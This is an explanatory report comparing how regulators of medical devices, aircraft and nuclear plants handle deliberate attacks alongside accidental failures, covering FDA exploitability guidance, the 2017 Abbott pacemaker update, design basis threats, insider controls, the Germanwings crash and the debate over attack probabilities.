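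The software bill of materials helps manufacturers trace flaws in shared software, a problem that physical wear does not cause. Pumps, monitors and scanners from competing companies may all contain the same purchased networking software. The FDA mentions two sets of flaws in such shared components, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, which raised safety concerns about devices in many clinical specialties. A manufacturer with a good inventory can search it for the affected component on the day a flaw is published. The FDA also wants to know when support for each component ends. An inventory cannot reveal undiscovered flaws or show whether an attacker can reach a flawed component.

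Section 524B applies when a manufacturer seeks permission to sell a device, so a pump that a hospital bought in 2015 may not be covered until the manufacturer needs permission for a modified version. Many manufacturers get permission by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but they cannot rely on security that was acceptable when the older device went on sale. In the FDA's example, a company applies to sell nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a recently discovered threat. The software could fail the comparison because the threat has changed, even if the older product had no encryption either.

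The FDA also treats security as part of its quality rules. Since 2 February 2026, those rules have incorporated by reference ISO 13485, the international standard on quality management for medical devices. This made a voluntary standard compulsory in the United States. The FDA bases its questions about attackers on the standard's clauses on design and risk management.

### Exploitability in place of likelihood

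The FDA says that because security failures are hard to predict, "it is not possible to assess and quantify the likelihood" of an incident from historical data or modelling. It says manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, meaning how feasible or easy it is to exploit a vulnerability, and by what technical means. The FDA contrasts this with the probabilities in ISO 14971 and recommends two separate but connected risk assessments.

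The FDA considers the exploitation of known vulnerabilities and weak security controls to be a "reasonably foreseeable" failure, whereas under IEC 61508 engineers have to decide for themselves whether a malicious act is reasonably foreseeable. A pump manufacturer seeking US approval therefore has much less room to argue that an attack is too unlikely to consider.

A manufacturer can either assume the worst case for exploitability or justify a milder rating for the device's whole life. The FDA warns that the rating is likely to worsen over time. If a hired tester broke into the device before launch, attackers will probably find it easier in later years, as in the car example after the expert's method became public. The FDA also wants manufacturers to design devices without any of the flaws in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

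The assessment starts from a threat model, which the FDA says should state its assumptions and cover the device, everything connected to it and every stage from the supply chain to disposal. For example, the FDA recommends assuming that "an adversary controls the network" and can alter, drop and replay messages. Anderson and Needham described essentially the same opponent in 1995. The assumption covers what the attacker can do on the network, but not who the attacker is, how much money they have or what they want, so a manufacturer does not have to guess whether criminals or governments are interested in infusion pumps.

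Security results are difficult to incorporate into the safety assessment. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe how they do this but does not prescribe a method. A company could mistakenly treat a difficult attack as a rare one by entering "low exploitability" as "remote probability" on its ISO 14971 chart. A safer method would assess severity alongside exploitability without converting the result to a probability, though the company would then need a separate rule for deciding which risks to accept.

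### Three causes of the same overdose

The pump can deliver the same overdose in each case, but the manufacturer has to produce different evidence.

| Cause | What the manufacturer assesses | Main documents | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn valve (random hardware failure) | Failure rate, chance of injury and severity | ISO 14971 | Stronger valve, flow alarm |
| Software reads 5.0 as 50 (systematic failure) | Severity and the chance that staff catch the error | ISO 14971, IEC 62304 | Testing, upper limit on the rate |
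| Forged command (attack) | Exploitability and severity | SW96, IEC 81001-5-1, FDA guidance; result passed to ISO 14971 | Proof of who sent the command, patches |

Some measures protect against both accidents and attacks. A fixed upper limit on a pump's flow rate would stop an overdose caused by a software error or by a forged command for ten times the dose. But if an attacker can change the limit, it protects only against the error. The FDA therefore recommends that devices check incoming values against safe limits and also protect their critical settings.

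Other measures work only against accidents. Many devices attach a cyclic redundancy check to each message, which is a number calculated from the message's contents. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. A common version has 65,536 possible values, so a badly garbled message will get through about 1 time in 65,536, which is good protection against electrical noise. But an attacker can calculate the right number for a forged command, and the device will accept it every time. The FDA tells manufacturers not to rely on these checks for security. A message authentication code is a similar check calculated with a secret key, which an attacker would have to steal before forging a command.

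A software mistake can also move from one row of the table to another without any change to the code. The pump might misread the rate only when a nurse presses two keys within a few milliseconds of each other. Testers who see this once in a million infusions might reasonably leave it. The FDA warns that an attacker may look for this sort of anomaly and find a way to trigger it continuously. A list of accepted defects therefore needs a second review by people who think about attackers.

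The number of patients matters too, because an intruder who can reach one pump on a network may be able to reach 200. The FDA asks for a "multi-patient harm view", a description of how the device and its surroundings would withstand an attack on many patients at once. In its example, all the bedside monitors on a network restart together and the hospital has too few staff to watch every patient. Losing one monitor for a minute might be harmless if a nurse could go to the bedside.

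### The 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017 Abbott released new firmware, the software built into a device, for several pacemaker models it had acquired with St. Jude Medical. About 465,000 patients were at risk, according to *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*.

*Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes three flaws. An attacker near the patient could bypass the pacemaker's check on who was sending commands and then change its settings. The attacker could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the radio. Two of the models transmitted patient information without encryption. Researchers had publicly demonstrated attacks but not released the code, and an attacker would have needed considerable skill.

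CISA graded the flaws 7.5, 5.3 and 3.1 out of 10 with CVSS, the scoring system from which the car standard borrows its exploitability formula. All three have the same values for location, complexity, access rights and user involvement, so the formula gives the same result for each:

8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.6

The scores therefore differ only in the consequences, which CVSS measures for the computer and not for the patient. It rates the drained battery as a loss of availability and cannot record whether the patient's heart would keep beating without the pacemaker. A manufacturer therefore needs to judge medical severity separately, using ISO 14971.

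A clinician had to install the firmware with a programming device, and Abbott warned that the update could cause the pacemaker to lose its settings, switch to a backup mode or stop working. Its medical advisers recommended that doctors discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit. For patients who depended on the pacemaker for every heartbeat, they recommended that doctors consider doing the update at a site that could provide temporary pacing and replace the device.

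Abbott (2019) reported that by September 2019 clinicians had carried out more than 406,000 updates on its pacemakers and defibrillators, with complications in 0.032%, or about 130 cases. Most of these involved discomfort from the backup settings. Major harms such as fainting occurred in 0.0002%, or about one patient. At that rate, updating the devices of all 465,000 pacemaker patients would cause about one major harm. Preventing a single attack that would seriously injure one of them would offset that harm, leaving aside the milder complications.

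These are the manufacturer's own figures, and nobody had them in August 2017. Doctors could eventually measure the risk of the update, but they still had no rate for attacks, so each had to weigh a small known risk against a risk of attack that might have been zero. Abbott estimated that about 25% of its active devices had received the firmware update by September 2019, and the publisher Elsevier still reported fewer than 25% in *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022).

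Delaying a security update can harm a patient even if no one attacks the device. Elsevier's release describes only one case, a woman whose defibrillator gave her unnecessary shocks, probably because she had not received firmware meant to strengthen its security. But a single update often fixes both security flaws and accidental faults. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA notices, describes April 2018 firmware for Abbott defibrillators that closed security holes and also made the device vibrate to warn patients if the battery was draining fast. Lithium clusters caused the drain by forming abnormal electrical connections. A patient who refused the update because an attack seemed unlikely would also have missed the battery warning.

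Section 524B would not have solved this problem, because patients can still decline the patches it requires manufacturers to make available. The FDA does ask manufacturers to track, to the extent known, how long patches take to reach devices in use. It also expects them to assess older versions still in use separately, because patients with those versions face a different risk.

### Locked devices in an emergency

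Unlike a typical chemical plant, an infusion pump may have no safe state. Stopping an opioid is usually safer than giving too much, but stopping the adrenaline that keeps up a patient's blood pressure can kill within minutes. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to weigh benefit and risk before a device changes its normal function in response to a security event.

Passwords create a similar conflict. Suppose a nurse urgently needs to change the rate in 1 of every 1,000 infusions, and 1 in every 200 logins fails. With 4 million infusions a year, nurses will be locked out in 20 emergencies. A manufacturer can measure both frequencies in trials but has no comparable number for the attacks the password prevents, so a committee that looks only at the figures will tend to remove the password.

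The FDA's 2014 guidance warned that security controls should not unreasonably hinder access to a device in an emergency. The current guidance, which replaced it, asks more generally that measures against security risks do not create new safety risks, and vice versa. It also suggests ways to reduce the conflict, such as requiring a physical action, like pressing a switch, as well as an electronic login for dangerous operations. Similarly, an emergency mode could let anybody standing at an infusion pump change the rate by pressing a covered button, while the pump would reject the same command from the network and record who was logged in nearby. This would keep out a remote intruder but not a malicious visitor or staff member.

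Secure emergency access is harder to provide for implants because a patient may collapse far from the clinic that holds the credentials. A single key for every pacemaker would help emergency doctors, but the FDA advises against designs in which breaking into one device reveals the keys to others. As an alternative, it gives the example of a device programmer that gains extra privileges through near-field communication, a very short-range radio link. A transmitter elsewhere in the room cannot produce the same signal, so physical closeness serves as the credential, on the assumption that most people who get that close to an unconscious patient are trying to help.

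### Manipulated data in devices that use AI

The FDA applies the same security objectives to devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Several of its recommendations address part of the risk of deliberate attack on these devices. The threat model should cover the supply chain, which could include an outside company that provides training images. Devices should also verify that nobody has altered incoming data.

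The FDA acknowledges that cryptographic verification can show that data are unaltered but not that they are valid. If an attacker changes a scan before the scanner signs it, the signature will still be correct and the AI will analyse a false image. Checking that values fall within a safe range will not help much either, because an image can mislead the software even when every pixel has an ordinary brightness.

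Poisoned training data could also escape attention because the bill of materials is an inventory of software, and the FDA's definition does not mention training data. The guidance also lists changes that are unlikely to affect security, for which manufacturers can submit less documentation, including algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections as they were. A retrained model could fit that description, even if somebody had tampered with the new training images. The FDA was probably thinking of conventional software, and it says only that such changes are "unlikely" to affect security, but a manufacturer could read the passage as covering retraining.

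The FDA addressed these attacks more directly in January 2025, in draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The draft lists data poisoning, inputs altered to deceive a model, and theft of the model or of information about its training data. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they protect against such threats. The draft also describes how an attacker could cause bias or a gradual loss of accuracy. These problems can also arise without an attacker, for instance when a hospital starts treating a different group of patients, so a manufacturer that sees accuracy fall would have to investigate both explanations.

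## Aircraft and nuclear plants: describing the attacker in advance

The maker of a car or an infusion pump largely decides for itself which attackers to consider. In civil aviation and nuclear power, regulators make part of that decision. Aviation authorities specify the kind of act an aircraft must withstand, namely deliberate electronic interference by an unauthorized person. Nuclear regulators also describe the attackers, including their numbers, their weapons and any help from an employee.

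### One failure in a billion flight hours

Engineers assess the safety of aircraft systems using ARP4761, an SAE document revised in 2023. They list the ways systems could fail, classify each by its worst effect, and show that the more serious failures are rare enough. The same classes determine how strictly developers must work under DO-178C, RTCA's standard for aircraft software.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level |
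|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much heavier workload for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | No calculation needed | D |

Regulators derived the strictest limit from accident records. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of their systems had caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it:

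0.000001 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion flight hours for each failure.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year should therefore have each of these failures about once every 330 years.

DO-178C sets objectives for planning, testing and reviewing software, 71 at level A and 26 at level D. It gives no failure rate for software, because software mistakes are systematic failures. As with a SIL, the overall assessment combines calculated failure rates for hardware with a judgement about how carefully the software was developed.

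### How DO-326A and DO-356A treat an attack

RTCA's security documents follow the safety process closely. DO-326A sets out the steps and DO-356A the methods. They cover "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", a term the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also uses. *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), a proposed FAA rule, defines the term to cover human action that affects an aircraft through unauthorised access to, use of or alteration of its information or system interfaces. The definition includes malware but excludes physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

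Suppose a technician's laptop carries malware that alters the software in an aircraft's engine controllers. Safety engineers have already classified the loss of all engines in flight as catastrophic, so security engineers give an attack with that effect the same classification. They call it a threat condition, the counterpart of the safety engineers' failure condition.

The two teams use different evidence. The safety engineers can show that the controllers are separate and that each rarely fails. That evidence does not rule out an attack through the laptop, because a technician may connect it to every controller on the same night. The security engineers have to find the routes an attacker could take and judge how well the protections would hold. The FAA expects them to analyse the "likelihood of exploitation", but sets no numerical limit per flight hour. DO-356A also describes levels in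 words, and requires the threat level to be lower where the effect is more severe.

A figure for the likelihood of attack would be hard to support. According to *Aviation Cybersecurity*, a July 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, an aircraft's electronic systems. But even 300 million flight hours without a successful attack would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below one per 100 million hours, and that upper bound is ten times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

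The definition describes what the attacker does but not who they are. The FAA lists possible entry points, including maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport networks, satellite links and the tablets pilots use for charts. It leaves people who cut wires, contaminate fuel or deliberately botch maintenance to other federal agencies. As with the machinery specification IEC TS 63074, the same saboteur can be inside or outside the scope depending on whether they attack electronically or physically.

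It is less clear whether the proposed rule covers radio attacks. Jamming drowns out a signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. The rule excludes jamming but lists satellite navigation data among the sources of vulnerability, so it seems to cover at least some spoofing. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a second report with the same main title, found in September that the FAA had identified both threats but had not finished assessing the risks and remedies. It also warned that somebody could send pilots fraudulent text messages cancelling their clearances. Such a message could mislead a crew while the system worked normally, much as the Jeep's brakes worked normally when they responded to forged commands.

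### The unfinished American rule

The FAA's general airworthiness rules predate networked aircraft. Since the Boeing 787 programme, the agency has addressed cybersecurity through special conditions, extra requirements for one aircraft design. It issued 68 of these on cybersecurity between 2013 and 2022. The 2024 proposal would put the substance of these conditions into the general rules for large aircraft, engines and propellers. Manufacturers would have to identify and assess the security risks, reduce them as far as safety requires, and give airlines instructions for keeping the protections working.

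By July 2026 the rule was still a proposal, and GAO discussed what it would achieve "if finalized". The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News reported in *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) that, as of 1 June, the FAA had not sent a final version to the White House budget office for approval.

That same day the FAA published another special condition, for a new digital network that Honeywell wants to install in the Boeing 757-200. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) states that existing regulations and guidance "do not address potential security vulnerabilities" of this kind. Honeywell must protect the aircraft from unauthorised outside access, assess the threats, and provide procedures for maintaining the safeguards after later modifications.

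The delay probably has little effect on the protection of new designs, because the proposal would keep the requirements that manufacturers already meet. It would mainly make them uniform and align them with those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which added similar provisions to its specifications in July 2020. The FAA would save little, since 68 special conditions in ten years, at $13,498 each, cost about $92,000 a year. The FAA had no figures for what manufacturers would save.

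Regulators can also order security changes after they have approved an aircraft's design. In February 2026 the FAA ordered locking features for network interfaces on certain Bombardier aircraft to keep unauthorised people off the network, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

### The design basis threat

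Nuclear regulators start with a design basis threat, a state-approved description of the people who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. The operator has to design and test its protection against these people. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes guidance for governments, includes both outsiders and insiders in this description.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of the attacker but keeps the number of attackers and the details of their equipment secret. As revised in 2007, its rule on sabotage describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, and who know which equipment to destroy. They may come in one group or several, with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. An insider may give them information, open doors, disable alarms or join the fighting. The rule also lists an insider acting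 alone, vehicle bombs and a cyberattack.

A design basis threat lets an operator test a plant's defences without knowing how often anyone will attack it. The operator assumes the attack happens and works out whether the guards would stop it. Suppose an alarm sounds when attackers cross the outer fence. They need one minute to reach the building, two to break through the outer door and two more to break through the inner door. The guards arrive four minutes after the alarm, with a minute to spare. Now suppose an insider has switched off the fence alarm and unlocked the outer door. The first alarm sounds when the attackers start on the inner door, which holds for two minutes, so the guards arrive two minutes too late. American plants also test their defences with mock attacks.

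The description also limits what the operator has to do. American operators do not have to defend a plant against an attack by an enemy state, which is the government's job. Deciding where the operator's responsibility ends involves money as well as intelligence. In 2006 GAO examined how the Commission had revised its description after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Commission staff had dropped some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. They attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but GAO thought the process made it appear that the industry's view of what it could reasonably defend against had influenced the threat assessment.

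This is a weakness, but other sectors make the same choice less visibly. A car manufacturer that assumes a moderately skilled attacker has also decided how much defence to pay for, and no regulator has approved that assumption in advance. Officials can at least identify and correct errors in a design basis threat.

Describing the attacker in advance works better for armed attackers than for network intruders. A regulator can count rifles and calculate how long a steel door will resist explosives. A hacker's abilities are harder to list and change faster. US rules still require nuclear plants to protect their digital systems against cyberattacks up to and including the design basis threat.

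### IEC 62645: protection according to consequences

IEC 62645 sets requirements for protecting the computers that control and monitor a nuclear plant. The standard limits its scope to malicious acts "by digital means", according to the preview of its Slovenian edition, SIST's *Nuclear power plants* (2020). It excludes equipment failures, natural events and most human errors, because other nuclear standards cover them, but includes errors that weaken security, such as an employee leaving a protected port open.

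IEC 62645 requires each plant's security programme to comply with national requirements, which can convey the country's design basis threat to the plant's engineers. The standard sorts systems by the consequences of a compromise, based on factors including their importance to safety and to keeping the plant running. It has three security degrees, from S1, the strictest, to S3, with baseline measures below them. A computer that shuts down the reactor would normally belong in S1, even if it would be very difficult to attack.

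S1 is therefore unlike SL 4 in IEC 62443, which describes a capable attacker. Grading by consequences avoids guessing who will attack, and the grade does not change when someone publishes a new attack method. But it does not establish how strong the protection has to be. In *IEC Standard-Family on Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants*, Walter, Quinn and colleagues describe a companion standard, IEC 63096, that lists suitable measures for each degree and each phase of a system's life. Engineers still assess threats when they choose among these measures, and they repeat the assessment when new threats appear.

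### IEC 62859: which side gives way

Security measures can endanger a reactor. Encryption adds delay, a password can lock an operator out, and a software patch can introduce an error into a system that inspectors have already approved. IEC 62859 addresses these conflicts between security and safety. According to Walter and colleagues, its main rule is that cybersecurity must not interfere with the plant's safety objectives and must help to protect them.

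Safety takes priority where a security measure would slow down a safety function or make it less reliable. Engineers therefore design the overall control architecture and assign the safety functions first, then address the security requirements that affect the architecture, revising the design if necessary. They must also analyse how each security feature could fail and how that failure would affect safety.

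Suppose the reactor has to begin shutting down within 500 milliseconds of a dangerous reading, and the sensor, the computer and the electrical switches use 450 of them. Checking a cryptographic code on the sensor's message would take another 80 milliseconds, bringing the total to 530. The engineers cannot accept the delay, but they could use a faster processor, or leave the message unprotected and make sure nobody can reach the cable.

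The second half of the rule stops safety engineers from using the priority of safety as an excuse to leave out protection. If the code is too slow, the forged message still threatens the shutdown, and the plant needs another defence. That defence may be a locked room, but according to the preview of IEC's *Nuclear power plants* (2019), IEC 62859 excludes room access control and site surveillance, as IEC 62645 does. The two teams therefore have to coordinate with the team responsible for physical security.

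IEC 62859 also protects diversity, the use of different designs for safety functions that back each other up. Diversity may force an attacker to use two methods, as in the example of the two protective channels. But it also means two suppliers and two sets of software to keep secure. A security team might prefer a single well-protected product, but the standard does not allow this if it would weaken the plant's defence against design mistakes.

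When the European standards bodies considered adopting the first edition, two large countries voted against it because of the same passage. Walter and colleagues attribute the votes to possible misunderstandings of two bullet points, which the IEC amended in 2019. The clear order of priority is still an advance on the non-binding guidance in IEC TR 63069.

### How standards limit a trusted person

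An insider is an attacker who has legitimate access. Insiders can use their authority to pass barriers that stop outsiders, and they know where the important equipment is. They can wait months for a good opportunity or spread an attack over many harmless-looking steps. They may act under threat or without realising that an outsider is using them. Some AI researchers apply the idea of an insider to an AI model with access to its operator's systems.

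Employers first try to avoid hiring such people or to notice when an employee changes. US nuclear plants check applicants' backgrounds, assess them psychologically and train supervisors to report worrying behaviour. These checks can miss people with clean records, so security standards also limit the harm a trusted employee can do.

Graded access gives people only the permissions their work requires. An operator can read the settings of a shutdown system but cannot change them, and a maintenance engineer can change them only on the equipment assigned to them that day. This limits the damage from a disloyal employee or a stolen password. It works badly if people keep old permissions when they change jobs.

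Separation of duties divides a task so that nobody can complete it alone. One engineer writes a change to the shutdown program, a second reviews it and a third installs it. The person who asks to bypass an alarm cannot also approve the request. An insider then needs help or has to deceive colleagues, and each step leaves a record.

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in the same sensitive act. The IAEA expects both to know enough to recognise an unauthorised action, so an engineer's partner must be able to follow what appears on the screen. IEC 62443 includes a software version, called dual approval, but requires it only at SL 4, for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process.

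The benefit of requiring a second engineer to approve each change depends heavily on how carefully that engineer checks. Suppose 1 engineer in 10,000 would sabotage the plant. If the second engineer always checks properly, a saboteur needs a willing accomplice, and two engineers paired at random would both be willing only 1 time in 100 million. But if second engineers approve one change in five without reading it, a lone saboteur succeeds in one attempt out of five, and the rule reduces the risk by a factor of 5 instead of 10,000. Rotating the pairs makes it harder for a saboteur to improve these odds by choosing a colleague who never reads anything or by recruiting a friend.

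Two-person rules also slow people down. The US standards agency NIST, in its catalogue of security controls, tells organisations to consider the risk of delay where public safety may require an immediate response. An operator must be able to press the emergency shutdown button without first finding a colleague. A nuclear plant can let one person shut down the reactor but require two to disable the shutdown, because stopping the reactor is normally safer. A pilot has no equivalent option because an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

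### The cockpit door

After hijackers entered the cockpits of four American airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required stronger cockpit doors. International rules have required them on large passenger aircraft since November 2003. The doors must resist forced entry, small-arms fire and grenade fragments, and the pilots must be able to lock them from their seats.

The designers also considered a pilot who collapses. On the Airbus A320, crew members outside can enter an emergency code, which opens the door after a short delay if nobody in the cockpit reacts. But hijackers might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so a pilot inside can refuse the request and disable the keypad for several minutes. Whoever is in the cockpit has the final decision, on the assumption that this person is trustworthy.

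On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot, now alone, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and kept the door locked. The captain knocked, called and tried to break the door down. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

No part of the aircraft had failed. The autopilot followed a valid instruction, and the door kept people out as intended. Its lock could not distinguish a captain trying to save the aircraft from a hijacker. The FAA's definition of an electronic attack would not cover the co-pilot's act, because he was authorised to use the controls.

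Three days later EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. US airlines already did this, usually by having a flight attendant step in when a pilot left. The attendant only needs to know how to unlock the door for the other pilot.

EASA relaxed the recommendation in 2016, letting airlines decide based on their own risk assessments, and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. They argued that it had not made flying safer and had introduced new risks, such as the door staying open longer while people changed places. The practice also gave many more employees access to the cockpit. Deliberate crashes by pilots and attempts to storm a cockpit are both so rare that accident records are little help in judging which risk is greater. The airlines' argument is reasonable, but it rests on judgement, as EASA's original advice did.

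In their 2016 report, the French accident investigators, the BEA, did not recommend changing the lock. A way to override it from the cabin would have helped the captain, but also any hijacker who learned the method. The investigators concentrated on the co-pilot's health. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for him, but neither of them told the airline or the authorities. The investigators asked for clearer rules on when doctors may break confidentiality, and for measures to reduce pilots' fear of losing their income if they report an illness.

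EU rules adopted in 2018, which took effect in February 2021, require airlines to assess pilots psychologically before they start flying passengers and to give them access to a support programme. The assessment may miss an illness that develops years later. The support programme can help then, but only if pilots or their colleagues come forward, and a pilot who expects to be grounded still has a reason to stay silent.

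## Whether an attack has a probability, and whether safety and security need one analysis

Nobody knows how often someone will try to hack a car's brakes or sabotage a reactor. Some risk analysts think experts can still estimate useful probabilities for such attacks, while others think these estimates are misleading because attackers respond to defences. Specialists also disagree about whether to analyse accidents and attacks together.

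### The case for expert odds

The most detailed argument about attack probabilities concerned terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which targets to protect first. Many of its methods relied on a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that somebody attacks, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the resulting loss. Suppose experts put the chance of an attack on a dam at 1 in 1,000 a year, expect half of such attacks to succeed and estimate the damage at $2 billion. Multiplying the three gives a risk of $1 million a year (0.001 × 0.5 × $2 billion). Risk models in American national standards for the water industry are also based on this formula, according to *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*.

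*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defends the use of probability estimates for attacks. It treats a probability as a degree of belief, which an expert can state without a long record of attacks. Governments already act on such beliefs, but intelligence reports often express them in words that readers misunderstand. In 1951 an American intelligence report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the report, had meant a 65% chance, but readers at the State Department had assumed something much lower. When Kent asked his co-writers what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Stating the chance as a number would have revealed the disagreement before the report went out.

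Ezell and colleagues accept that experts find it very hard to give absolute odds of an attack. Comparisons are easier, such as whether terrorists are more likely to use stolen hospital material in a "dirty bomb" or to build a nuclear device. They also accept that attackers adapt, so they propose estimating the odds for current defences and again after each new defence. The failure rate an engineer estimates for a part also depends on conditions, such as operating temperature, so they see no fundamental difference between the two kinds of estimate.

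### Two targets and an attacker who adapts

Cox's *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explained that attackers look for weak and valuable targets, so strengthening one target changes the threat to it and to others. The three factors therefore depend on one another, and multiplying them gives the wrong answer.

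Suppose an attack would cause $100 million in damage at a port and $60 million at a power station, and experts think an attacker is equally likely to choose either. The expected loss from one attack is 0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $60 million, or $80 million. The defender can afford either to protect the port completely or to halve the damage at both sites.

| Defence | Expected loss if the odds stay equal | Loss if the attacker picks the costlier target |
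|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 |
| Protect the port completely | 30 | 60 |
| Halve the damage at both | 40 | 50 |

With fixed odds, protecting the port looks best because it leaves an expected loss of $30 million. But an attacker who sees the new defences will attack the power station instead and cause $60 million of damage. Against this attacker, halving the damage at both sites is better. Even if the experts' odds were right when they gave them, the defender made them wrong by acting on them.

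A defender who is unsure whether the attacker will adapt can assign a probability to that too. At 50%, both plans leave an expected loss of $45 million. If adaptation is more likely than that, the defender should divide the money. Fixed odds also leave out deterrence. If protecting the port persuades the attacker to give up, the loss is zero, and the National Research Council warns that analysts who ignore deterrence will understate a defence's value.

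*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses another example to show that keeping the defences secret does not solve the problem. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. Defending against B seems the obvious choice.

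But although the defender's original odds are correct, the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 40% chance that it will not, in which case the attacker tries A instead. If the attacker has that knowledge, defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), while dividing the defences saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000).

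Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. In an example Brown and Cox made up, 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, so a defender would strengthen defences against A. The attackers know that they sent nearly all their elite teams on type A attacks. Elite teams succeeded in 50% of type A attacks and 91% of type B, while ordinary teams succeeded in 5% and 10%. If better defences against A push both kinds of team towards B, their success rates will roughly double.

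### How far better estimates can help

Re-estimating the odds after each new defence, as Ezell and colleagues propose, would handle the example of the port and the power station. Once the port is safe, the experts can put the probability of an attack on the power station at 100%. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. But a defender has to compare the plans before paying for one, so the experts would have to predict how the attacker would respond to each. Those predictions would amount to the model of the attacker's decisions that the critics want.

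Private information is harder to deal with. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to Ezell, argues that analysts cannot allow for facts that only the attackers know. It cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing when forecasting political and military events. It also cites a US military project that aimed to forecast crises with 80% accuracy. The project's researchers found that they could come close with a simple model that relied heavily on what had happened in the previous period. A model that used only past values would miss the start of every new conflict.

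These results are a good reason to distrust precise odds, but defenders still have to divide their money. The National Research Council recommended that DHS explore game theory, models of attackers and defenders, and odds updated with new evidence, though it admitted that full game-theoretic methods were not yet ready for problems of realistic complexity. Brown and Cox prefer to list all the odds that fit what the defender knows and choose the plan with the smallest worst-case expected loss. For the port and the power station, that plan splits the money between them. A defender this cautious may prepare for a brilliant attacker when most real ones are opportunists, as Anderson and Needham found in banking.

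Some analysts estimate only what they can test. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, leaves the odds of an attempt to intelligence agencies and estimates only the probability that a particular attack on a military system would succeed. An attack tree starts with a loss and divides it into the steps that could cause it. Analysts multiply the steps' probabilities where the attacker needs every step and use another rule where any one step is enough.

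Bryant's example is a drone whose operators might include a spy. A study found 83 confirmed cases of American insiders taking information between 1985 and 2017, or about 1 in a million people. Bryant assumes that nine in ten spies go undetected, which raises the rate to 1 in 100,000, or a 0.2% chance that a system with 200 operators has a spy among them. This is a yearly rate, so the chance over 20 years of service would be about 4%. The rate at which people steal documents may also be a poor guide to how many would help to crash a drone.

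Even so, testers can check such an estimate. If analysts give 50 attacks a 7% chance each and testers succeed in 20 of them, the analysts' estimates were too low, whereas nobody can refute a rating of "medium". The result depends on how closely the testers resemble real attackers. Bryant also says researchers still have to validate the method on real, complex systems.

### What the standards use in place of a probability

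Most of the standards for plants, cars, medical devices and reactors avoid the dispute by rating something other than the frequency of attack.

| Substitute | Where it appears | What can change the rating | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker capability | Security levels in IEC 62443 | A new view of who might attack | Whether such an attacker is interested |
| Attack feasibility | ISO/SAE 21434 | A published method, cheaper equipment | Whether anybody will try |
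| Exploitability | FDA guidance | A newly found flaw, a ready-made tool | How often attacks will injure patients |
| Fixed reference threat | Design basis threat for nuclear plants | A regulator's decision | Attackers stronger than the description |

These substitutes avoid one of the errors in the two-target example. After the defender has protected the port, an analyst who rates each target separately will still report a possible loss of $60 million at the power station, rather than halving it by multiplying by the fixed probability of 0.5.

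However, none of the four can show whether a defence is worth its price. An easy attack that nobody wants to carry out may justify less spending on defence than a difficult but profitable one. A fixed reference threat is the best of the four for testing defences, provided its description is realistic.

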